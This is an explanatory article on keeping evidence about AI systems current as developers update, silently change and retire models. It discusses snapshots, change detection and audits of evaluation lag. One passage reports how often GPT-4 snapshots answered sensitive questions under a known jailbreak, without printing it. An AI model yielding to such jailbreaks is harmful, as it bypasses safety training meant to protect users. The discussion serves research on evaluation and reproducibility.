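# Keeping Evidence About AI Systems Current as Models Are Replaced

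## What a test of a named model shows, and how it goes out of date

Most of what researchers know about how AI systems behave comes from tests in which someone gives a named model a set of questions or tasks over a few days or weeks, marks the answers and publishes the score. Developers release new models every few months, and journals often take longer than that to publish a paper, so a newer model is often on sale by the time readers see the score. Readers must work out how much of the old result still holds. Medicine has long had a similar problem, because new trials overturn old advice, and it has developed methods for keeping its evidence current. But aspirin is still the same molecule that was tested in the trials, whereas ChatGPT in December 2026 runs on models that did not exist two years earlier.

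Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, illustrates the difficulty with a pair of sentences. One reports that GPT-4o, a model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, scored 68% in September 2024. The other reports that large language models, the general class of programs that produce text from patterns in a vast body of writing, score 68%. The sentence about GPT-4o records an event, and it will be as true in 2040 as it was on the day. The sentence about language models describes a population, and new models keep joining that population while old ones leave it. It can become false without anyone having made a mistake in the experiment. (It was a stretch even in September 2024, since one model is a poor sample of all of them.)

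### The parts of a result

Suppose the 68% came from 200 medical exam questions. The questions and their marking scheme form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. GPT-4o is a model family, a line of models that a developer sells under one name and that may contain many versions. One fixed version is called a snapshot, and developers usually put a date in its name, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

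A model's family name alone does not identify which version was tested. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's dated record of changes for programmers, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and added a new snapshot on 6 August. On 15 August it introduced chatgpt-4o-latest, which changed to match whatever GPT-4o model ChatGPT was using at the time. A researcher who wrote only "GPT-4o, September 2024" could have tested any of these.

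The result also depends on the configuration, which is everything besides the model that shapes its output in a test. This includes the instructions given before each question, tools such as web search, the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, the sampling settings (which control how much chance enters the choice of words) and the surrounding software. A fuller version of the result, which another team could act on, would read something like this: "gpt-4o-2024-08-06, run from 10 to 12 September 2024 with no web search and one attempt per question, answered 136 of 200 questions correctly."

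Many studies compare two conditions instead of reporting one score. If doctors got 76% of the same questions right with GPT-4o's help and 70% without it, the effect size, or magnitude of the difference, would be six percentage points. A systematic review finds, appraises and summarises all the research on a question by a stated method. Chen and colleagues published one in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that covered 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, as Iacono notes. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies statistically, for instance into one average effect. Pooling ten trials of aspirin makes the estimate for aspirin more precise, but pooling ten studies that each tested a different snapshot can produce a precise average for a mixture that no doctor will ever use.

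### Four ways evidence goes out of date

The GPT-4o result can go out of date if OpenAI changes the system but keeps the name, if OpenAI withdraws the model, if a successor (a later model that replaces an earlier one in the same family or the same use) takes over, or if the benchmark stops measuring what it measured in 2024. Some of these changes can prevent other researchers from reproducing the result, that is, running the same test and getting the same score. Others leave the result reproducible but of little help to anyone deciding what to do today.

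Changes to a model that keeps its name are the hardest to spot. On 10 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning on two of its ChatGPT settings and, by mistake, also shortened it on Extended, the setting meant for harder questions. It restored Extended on 4 February. A team that tested GPT-5.2 on Extended in late January therefore measured a system that existed for 25 days, and a team repeating the work in March could get a different score even if neither made a mistake. The same problem can also affect programmers who use models through OpenAI's programming interface (the API). In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images, three days after releasing them, and advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who wants to apply a score from that week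 has to find out whether the test was run before or after the fix, because the models' names did not change.

Withdrawal is easier to see, because developers announce it. OpenAI classes its API models as active, deprecated (still working but with a retirement date) or shut down. The August and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o are deprecated and will stop accepting requests on 14 January 2027. After that, outside researchers will have no ordinary way to put the 200 questions to the model again, although OpenAI may arrange dedicated capacity for some customers. They can still check whatever the original team saved, and can re-mark the model's answers if the team kept them. The score stays true, but once the model is out of use it serves only as a baseline for later models.

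A successor can replace a model in most use long before that. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that most ChatGPT use had shifted to GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The API did not change. So from February 2026 to January 2027, a researcher can rerun the old test on the old snapshot, while almost nobody using ChatGPT gets an answer from it. OpenAI moved existing conversations and users' customised ChatGPT assistants to the closest newer equivalents of the retired models, so a clinic with such an assistant could end up using a different model without anyone there having decided to switch.

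A paper's margin of error doesn't account for a change of model, which can shift a score by far more. With 136 right answers out of 200, the usual 95% margin is about 6.5 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.065), which allows only for luck in which questions went into the test. Iacono compares the scores OpenAI published for two of its models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. GPT-4o scored 33.2%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 74.9%. Prompts, tools and test software also differed, so the 41.7-point gap doesn't measure the change of model alone, but even half of it would be more than three times the 6.5-point margin. Smaller steps between models can exceed that margin too. OpenAI reported a gain of 11 points on a medical benchmark, HealthBench Professional, between GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July.

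The test can also become less informative while the model stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Once models score that close to the maximum, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. If exam questions circulate online, developers may also collect them in the training data of later models, and a rise from 68% to 95% would then reflect both skill and memory. These problems don't prevent anyone from reproducing GPT-4o's 68%, but they make it harder to interpret a comparison with today's models, which is usually the reason for looking up the old score.

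### Model age and claim currency

Iacono argues against discounting a study because of its age, and distinguishes model age from claim currency. Model age is the number of days from the release of the newest model in a study to the study's publication (the study's evaluation lag). Claim currency is how far the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and products have changed. A study with a model age of 500 days can remain the best evidence about that model and the people who used it. A score for a 20-day-old product can mislead immediately if the product sends some requests to a different model, or if the researchers present the score as a fact about "AI".

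Accuracy scores and rankings go out of date fastest. A score describes one model's performance on one benchmark, so it doesn't describe the model that replaces it. Rankings go out of date even more easily, because a new model from any developer can change them. Among claims about ability, claims that language models cannot do a task are the most likely to go out of date, because a single success by a later model refutes them, while a claim that a language model can do the task stays true as models improve.

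Findings about people and institutions tend to last longer. A study of a clinic might find that an AI assistant saved no time because a doctor had to sign off every reply. That rule belongs to the clinic, so a better model would not change it. The same study might find that nurses soon stopped checking the assistant's answers. This finding also depends on the model, and how long it lasts depends on which of the model's features led the nurses to trust it. If they trusted its fluent, confident prose, their trust will probably carry over to the next model, which will be fluent too. If they trusted it because its answers were usually right, their trust may rise or fall with the next model's accuracy. Iacono's ordering of claims from fast-ageing to slow-ageing is plausible on these grounds, but it is a proposal based on 40 hand-picked publications, and Iacono has not validated it as a guide to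 when claims expire.

An Oxford University study found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they put their questions. According to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose pointed out that the participants had used only GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2. This is a strong objection to using the study's error rate as a current figure. It is a weaker objection to the finding about how people ask, since a new model does not make patients better at describing their symptoms. However, a newer model might ask for the missing details, so the same vague question could lead to sound advice. Finding out whether it does would require a new trial with real users.

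### The pace of releases in 2026

How often such disputes come up depends on how quickly developers replace their models. These are OpenAI's main general-purpose releases from July to November 2026:

- 9 July: GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna)
- 3 September: GPT-6 Astra
- 22 September: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna
- 29 September: GPT-6.1 Sol
- 26 October: GPT-6.1 Terra
- 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol

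The dates up to October come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, and the programmer Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, reported the company's November announcement the day it was made. OpenAI's flagship changed twice in 131 days, and GPT-6 Sol had a successor within a week. A study published on 17 November with a model age of 281 days, the median in Iacono's audit, would have tested no model released after early February. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and both Astra models all came out after that.

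Even the release date needs care, because some people get access to a model earlier and it can change before launch. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a limited group on 26 June, 13 days before the general release (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Early reviewers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and tasks abandoned halfway. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch and that some reviewers had probably missed them (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). If he is right, some of the first published evidence about GPT-6.2 described a system that the public never received.

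Some users stay on an old model after a new one appears, so evidence about the old model remains relevant for longer than release dates suggest. Fortune (2026) estimated that the 0.1% of ChatGPT users who stayed with GPT-4o came to roughly 100,000 people a day. Software can also stay on an old model for years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept it running in the API until 23 October 2026, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks when products lose support. The site still listed GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as active in late November.

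If a hospital's software still sends questions to gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the September 2024 score is direct evidence about the tool its doctors use, and a new paper on GPT-6.2 Astra is very little help to them. This will change on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI shuts the snapshot down. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, as the replacement. The hospital will then need Luna's score on the 200 exam questions, which it can't get from a score for the frontier model, the most capable one publicly available at the time.

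## When the tested model changes or is withdrawn

A hospital whose software requests gpt-4o-2024-08-06 has some protection against the model changing, because that name refers to one snapshot until OpenAI shuts it down. Many studies and products use less specific names. To work out what a study tested, and whether anyone can test it again, a reader has to know how the provider matches the requested name to a model.

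### What a model name refers to

The provider's server first looks up the model name. If the name belongs to a snapshot, the server uses one fixed set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. If the name is an alias, the server uses the snapshot it currently points to, and the provider can later point it to a different one.

Snapshots and aliases are easy to confuse. Among Anthropic's Claude models, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest snapshot of that version. But claude-sonnet-4-6, which looks like another alias, is a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation and now gives every updated version a new name. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week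 of its release. A team that used an alias for a month-long experiment could therefore have tested different models at the start and the end.

After the lookup, a router passes the request to one of many machines. Software around the model may add hidden instructions (the system prompt), screen the question and answer for safety, and apply the sampling settings. Anthropic warns that the router, the safety filters and the sampling software can change while the weights stay the same, and that these changes occasionally have minor effects on behaviour.

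The effects can be significant. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt on three occasions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other.

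Chat products can also use software to pick a model for each message. A provider might use a lighter model at busy times, or send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. "ChatGPT, March 2026" could then refer to a mixture of models in proportions the researcher can't see. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-5.1 stayed in the API after the company removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, as GPT-4o had after its own removal. A paper therefore also needs to specify whether the researchers used the product or the API.

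### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of a changing model, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared how OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4 answered the same questions. In one task, the model had to think step by step and say whether a number such as 17077 was prime. In the first version of the paper, the March snapshot got 97.6% of 500 questions right and the June snapshot got 2.4%. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 7.4% to 86.8%.

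But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without doing any arithmetic. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out this flaw and tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Each number was the product of two primes above 30, so the model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. The March snapshot labeled nearly all of these numbers prime, and the June snapshot labeled nearly all of them composite. On this evidence, OpenAI's update had replaced one habitual guess with another. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the March answers and found that the model often listed the right divisors to try but, without trying any, wrote that none of them worked.

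They argued that Chen and colleagues had found a change in behaviour but had not shown a loss of capability. A model gets most of its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which developers don't repeat for an update. They do repeat fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that affects which of those capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. The coding results fit this account. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, but the June snapshot had started putting formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct.

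Chen and colleagues revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy on the new test fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June snapshot called almost every number composite. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this evenly split set, so the June figure supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The March figure fits it less well. If the March snapshot still got about 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to average 84%, and a model that nearly always guessed "prime" could not have done that. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed the composites with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise. This may explain the difference, since the March snapshot could probably recognise some of them.

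It is harder to say whether the June snapshot had lost that ability or had just stopped using it. Its average answer in the first test had shrunk from 821 characters to 4, so it was no longer writing out any steps. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the cause made little difference to someone whose software depended on the old behaviour. At least one change was for the better. When given a well-known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), the March snapshot directly answered 78% of 100 sensitive questions, and the June snapshot answered 31%.

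Tests on which one answer is correct too often distort comparisons between snapshots of a model. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested two versions of Claude 3.5, labelled July and October. On 1,000 research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, the July version scored 33.1% and the October version 50.3%. The paper calls this the least reliable of its four question sets, partly because "yes" is the right answer too often, which rewards a model that leans towards yes. On the emergency medicine questions, the October version did slightly worse than the July version (90.7% against 94.6%).

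### Detecting a silent change

Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing two snapshots because OpenAI had given each snapshot its own name. If a provider changes a model and keeps the name, outsiders have to infer the change from the model's answers. They can send a set of prompts, record the answers, and later send the same prompts again. But models choose words partly by chance, so the two sets of answers will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed. A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

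Suppose a researcher describes a borderline patient to a model and asks whether the patient needs a scan. She asks 100 times in September and gets 60 yeses, then asks 100 times in October and gets 45. To see whether the 15-point gap could be luck, she shuffles all 200 answers, deals them into two piles of 100 and notes the gap in yeses between the piles. She repeats this thousands of times. If the model hasn't changed, the month an answer came from makes no difference, so the shuffled piles show how large a gap luck can produce. Here, just under 5% of the shuffles give a gap of 15 points or more.

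If she had set her threshold at 5% in advance, she would conclude that the model had changed. But at that threshold, about one test in 20 raises an alarm when nothing has changed, so if she tests every week, she should expect two or three false alarms a year (52 × 0.05 = 2.6). With a threshold of 0.1%, she would get about one every 19 years, but she would need more answers to notice a real change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%, she needs about 170 answers in each set at the 5% threshold and about 370 at 0.1%. With the 100 she collected, she would miss a fall of that size about half the time, even at the 5% threshold.

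Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, extended this method from yes-or-no answers to whole passages of text. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each, and measured how closely the continuations matched, position by position. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a change about three times in four. The changes included quantization, in which a provider stores a model's weights less precisely to save money, and hidden watermarks in the text.

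They then tested companies that host Llama, a family of open-weight models. Meta, the developer, publishes the weights for anyone to download, so they had an original to compare with. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints (each is one model as offered by one company) produced text that differed from that of Meta's own weights. The output of Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5's did. Different output isn't necessarily worse. On a coding test, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the difference in scores, so a detected difference is a reason to rerun the benchmark but can't replace doing so.

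The test has trouble with mixtures of models. When Cai, Shi and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly substituted another model for 20% of requests in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test did no better than chance. Faults like Anthropic's, which affected 16% of one model's requests at their worst, could therefore be hard to catch this way. Cai, Shi and colleagues also found that differences in server software can make two copies of the same model look different. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another method, meant to need fewer requests and to work against providers who try to evade an audit. It draws one answer per prompt from the provider and several from a trusted copy of the model, then checks where the provider's answer ranks among the others. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. But nobody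 outside OpenAI has a trusted copy of GPT-4o, so outsiders can't use this method to check it.

For closed models, an auditor can compare an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior. The main obstacle used to be cost, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some APIs report the probability the model assigned to each candidate for the next token. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and tracked the probabilities for the first token of the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost 14 cents a year for one endpoint, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

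They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed no detectable change between June and December 2025. That is good news for the hospital if it gets the model directly from OpenAI, but the same method flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service during those months. When the researchers asked some of the other companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method cannot show whether a company changed the model or only the machines it runs on.

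Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported these probabilities. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a method that needs only the text of the answer. They set the temperature, a sampling setting, as low as possible, so that the model nearly always picks the likeliest token. Then they search for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the likeliest. The model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, until a small change to its weights breaks the tie and only one appears. If the tie is exact, ten answers in a row will agree by chance only about 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰), but three answers will agree 25% of the time. The researchers took only three answers a day for each prompt, so they used up to five prompts per endpoint and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

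In one study, 8 of 53 endpoints changed over 23 days. One change has been publicly explained. On 29 January, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. The study's results imply about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the 2025 study. Neither figure is a good estimate for commercial models in general, because the first study covered only endpoints that report probabilities and the 2025 study covered only cheap ones.

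Providers can also make these checks harder without intending to. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. An auditor using that version can't run the tie-based test as designed, and a researcher using it can't repeat an old study at temperature 0, even if the snapshot is still available.

### When the developer retires the model

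Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, estimated how often biomedical papers depend on models that were already retired or soon would be. They searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for studies published from 2022 to March 2026 that applied a named model to a biomedical task. They found 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the developer had already retired the model by the time the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years.

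Most of those papers appeared while the model was still available. Only 2.9% of all mentions were of a model that had already been withdrawn, and where the developer had set a retirement date, it fell on average 546 days after publication. Some models were withdrawn much sooner. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and 33.1% of the 172 papers on it came out after its retirement. Readers of those papers could not repeat the work through Anthropic's API, though Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host.

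The 41.6% is now too low. When Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their dates, OpenAI had not said when it would retire GPT-4o, so they counted none of its 1,318 mentions. OpenAI announced on 14 October that it would shut the model down in January 2027. If all of those mentions came from papers published within two years of the shutdown, the total would rise to 56%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because papers from 2024 fall outside the two years. The count also leaves out papers that name only "ChatGPT" or "Claude" in the abstract, because nobody can match those names to a retirement date. Some of these papers may give the exact version in the main text, as reporting checklists increasingly require.

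Wolfrath and colleagues' own study has the same problem. They used gpt-4o-2024-08-06, through Azure, to extract the model names from the abstracts. Two people checked 50 of the extractions and found an average accuracy of 96.2%, but OpenAI will withdraw that snapshot from its own API within months of the paper appearing.

Developers give little notice before withdrawing a model, by the standards of academic publishing. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns, but the dates it lists for GPT-4o are only three months apart. A team could submit a paper, wait four months for the reviews, and find that it can no longer run the extra experiment the reviewers want.

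### What can be preserved

The argument over GPT-4 and the primes shows the uses and limits of saved material. Chen and colleagues published their questions and the models' answers, so Narayanan and Kapoor could see that all the numbers were prime and that the March snapshot had skipped the divisions. Anyone who has those files can still check both points, even though OpenAI shut GPT-4 down in October 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted to know what the models would do with composite numbers. The files didn't include any, so they had to run the snapshots themselves. A critic who thought of the same objection today would have no ordinary way to test it.

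Saving the outputs is still the easiest remedy for researchers to use on their own. It costs little and needs no permission from the developer, although patient data may limit what a medical team can publish. To be useful later, the archive should include the exact prompts, settings, dates and every answer, because a table of scores would not have revealed the skipped divisions.

Using a dated snapshot, or one of Anthropic's newer fixed model names, keeps the weights constant during a study and for some months afterwards. The surrounding software can still change, and the snapshot or name stops working on the model's retirement date. This method also can't preserve what ordinary users got from a chat product, which may have had a different system prompt or sent some messages to another model.

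Open-weight models last longer because anyone who has downloaded a copy can run it indefinitely. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend them for work that must stay reproducible, such as evidence for clinical guidelines, with the weights archived alongside the paper. Researchers have to keep and run their own copy, or at least check the host's version against it, since 34 of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected in 2025 were on hosted versions of open-weight models. Even with identical weights, different chips or software can produce slightly different answers. Some models are also too large for most users to run. In 2024, most people who wanted the largest Llama model had to rent it from a host. The greatest limitation is that a hospital using GPT-4o needs evidence about that model, which tests of Llama don't provide. Closed commercial models made up 77.7% of the mentions in Wolfrath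 and colleagues' count.

For closed models, only the developer can keep the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term. It says that it retires models to free capacity for new ones, acknowledges that researchers lose access as a result, and hopes to make past models public again "at some point". The commitment is worth having because a deleted model can't be recovered. But researchers can't test a model while its weights are only in storage, and Anthropic has set no date for giving them access. If it does so in 2030, reproducing what users saw in 2026 will also require the system prompts and safety filters from that year. OpenAI may provide dedicated capacity to keep a model running after a shutdown, but customers have to arrange it with the sales team, which an academic group that wants to rerun 200 questions once is unlikely to do.

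Developers could probably meet most of researchers' needs more cheaply by bringing each retired model back for a few days a year and letting outside teams submit questions. Neither company has promised this. Until one does, the best time to compare an old model with its replacement is while both are running, and OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both before they switch. The hospital has until 14 January to put its 200 questions to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and GPT-6 Luna under the same conditions and save both sets of answers. Researchers have six days left to make such a comparison for GPT-5, which OpenAI will shut down on 11 December.

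## The age of the models in published studies

Papers about GPT-5 will keep appearing after OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December. Three audits from 2026 measured how old the tested models are when a paper comes out. All three found that most papers test models well behind the newest ones. The size of this gap and the reasons for it are less certain than they appear from the headline figures.

The simplest measure is model age in days. Iacono found a median of 281 days across 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. One dental study came out three days after the journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old.

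In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model had a successor by the publication date, but only three research teams clearly reran part of their work on a newer model. One team, studying ChatGPT's advice on prolonged epileptic seizures, added GPT-5 within three weeks of its release. Iacono picked the studies for variety, with an AI model's help, and coded them alone. The figures therefore can't be generalized beyond these 40 studies.

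### Medical studies since 2023

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026 and used a program to search the titles and abstracts for model names. About half of the records (5,775) named a model that they could date. Among those records, the mean evaluation lag rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (eighteen months) in spring 2026.

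Some of this rise in lag was unavoidable. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so researchers studying it in early 2023 could not have tested an old model. Since then, every model family without new releases has grown three months older each quarter. To allow for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated how fast the lag would have grown if researchers had never switched families.

For example, suppose half of all papers test family A and half test family B, and both have a lag of one quarter. A year later, A has had no new releases, so its lag is five quarters, while B's developer has kept updating it and its lag is still one quarter. If researchers haven't switched, the mean lag has risen by two quarters, to three (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1). If A's share has fallen to 25% of papers, the mean lag has risen by only one quarter, to two (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1), so switching has offset half of the rise.

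Bin Tareaf and colleagues did the same with the real families, holding each one's share of papers at its 2023 level. The mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by spring 2026. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so researchers' switching to newer models offset about 56% of the expected growth (1 − 0.329 ÷ 0.753).

These figures may understate the lag. If an abstract names GPT-4, Bin Tareaf and colleagues date the model by the newest GPT-4 version available when the paper came out, whichever version the team used. When they assumed instead that every team had used the first version of its model family, the lag grew by 0.673 quarters per quarter, about twice as fast. The figures can also overstate the lag, because the table of release dates stops at the end of 2025. A June 2026 paper on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that April, therefore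 counts as two quarters behind.

### Slow trials or old models?

Randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients or doctors by chance to use an AI system or do without it, usually give the best evidence about whether the system helps. The collection contained only 84 of them, and 58 named a model in the title or abstract. Their median lag was seven quarters, compared with one quarter for preprints. After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that trials tested models 4.62 quarters older at the median than ordinary empirical studies did. The difference in means was smaller, at 1.57 quarters, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

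Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials are out of date mainly because of the models researchers choose, not because trials take years, and that researchers could choose differently. They call a model family discontinued if its developer has released nothing new in it since the start of 2024. Of the trials, 62% tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of the other families, trials lagged only 0.02 quarters behind ordinary studies.

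Their data can't support that conclusion. If two trials both started in spring 2023 and were published in spring 2025, one testing GPT-3.5 and the other the original GPT-4, the GPT-3.5 trial would get a lag of nine quarters, because that family's last release in their table was in early 2023. The GPT-4 trial would get a lag of zero, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the quarter of publication. Yet both trials took two years and tested a model that was new when they began. For families that are still being updated, the measure doesn't reflect how long a trial took. Only 22 trials fell into this group, but a larger sample would have the same problem.

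Slow trials are also more likely to end up in the discontinued group. Researchers who started a trial in spring 2023 could hardly have avoided using a model that now counts as old, whereas most preprints in the collection came later, when newer models were available. Adjusting for publication date doesn't solve this, because the models in a trial and a preprint published in the same month may have been chosen two years apart.

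The program also counts "ChatGPT" on its own as GPT-3.5, even in a 2026 paper. As printed, its search patterns would count "ChatGPT-4o" the same way unless the abstract also contained "GPT-4o" as a separate word. This probably affects trials more than other studies, because only half of the trials gave a version, access date or similar detail in the title or abstract, compared with 83% of the studies that compared models.

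Test dates could distinguish between the two explanations, and Iacono lists them for some studies. Cheung and Zhang questioned GPT-4o about the nature of science on 25 October 2024, 165 days after its release. Their article came out 474 days after the test, so the test came about a quarter of the way between the model's release and publication. In nine of the 13 journal articles for which Iacono gives a test period, the last dated tests took place more than 180 days before publication. These teams only had to question a model or mark its output. A trial that recruits patients would usually take longer.

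Researchers' choice of model also affects how old the models in a study are. In three of Iacono's preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old, which journal delays can't explain. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models used as research tools and found that use of the models released in 2019 peaked four years after release, which is too long to be mainly publication delay. Use of models released in 2023 peaked after 1.5 years, but the data end in 2025, so a much later peak could not have shown up yet.

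Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers name the newest available model when they register a trial, or design the trial so they can replace the model. If slow research causes much of the lag, the first suggestion won't be enough, because a model that is new at registration can be two years old at publication.

### Distance from the frontier

A model's age in days is also a poor measure of its capability. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the gap in capability instead. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers published from January 2022 to April 2026, and used a language model to pick out 18,574 that tested a named language model. They compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the frontier model at the time of the test. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI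 calculates by combining many benchmark scores. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the median paper was roughly ten months of progress behind. The gap was widening by about four points a year.

But Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess most of the test dates. They obtained usable full texts for about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a test date. For every other paper, they assumed the test was run 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or a little over three months of progress.

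One possible reason is that most tests took place earlier than the 180-day rule assumes. A paper would then be compared with a frontier model that did not exist when the team ran its test. The size of the gap is very sensitive to this assumption:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 |
| 90 days | 12.63 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 270 days | 7.74 |
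| 365 days | 3.83 |

Assuming a delay of a year brings the gap for all papers close to the 3.52 points for papers with known test dates. The long delays in Iacono's journal articles also suggest that 180 days is too short. However, researchers who report their test dates may also be more careful to use a recent model, and reporting varies by field, with 28% of papers in medicine giving a date compared with 5% in coding. Hiding the 746 known dates, applying the 180-day rule to those papers and measuring how much their median gap grows would help show whether the assumed delay explains the difference.

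The guess about the delay between testing and publication hardly matters to someone reading a paper on the day it appears, because the gap that day is close to the zero-day figure of 14.84 points. The guess does change the estimate of how much of the gap built up during the delay. If tests typically took place a year before publication, the median paper was about four points behind when the team ran its test, and most of the gap built up afterwards. If the delay was 180 days, most of the gap already existed at the time of the test. The comparison is rough because the medians come from slightly different sets of papers, and Gringras and Salahshoor warn against reading the differences as the effect of peer review.

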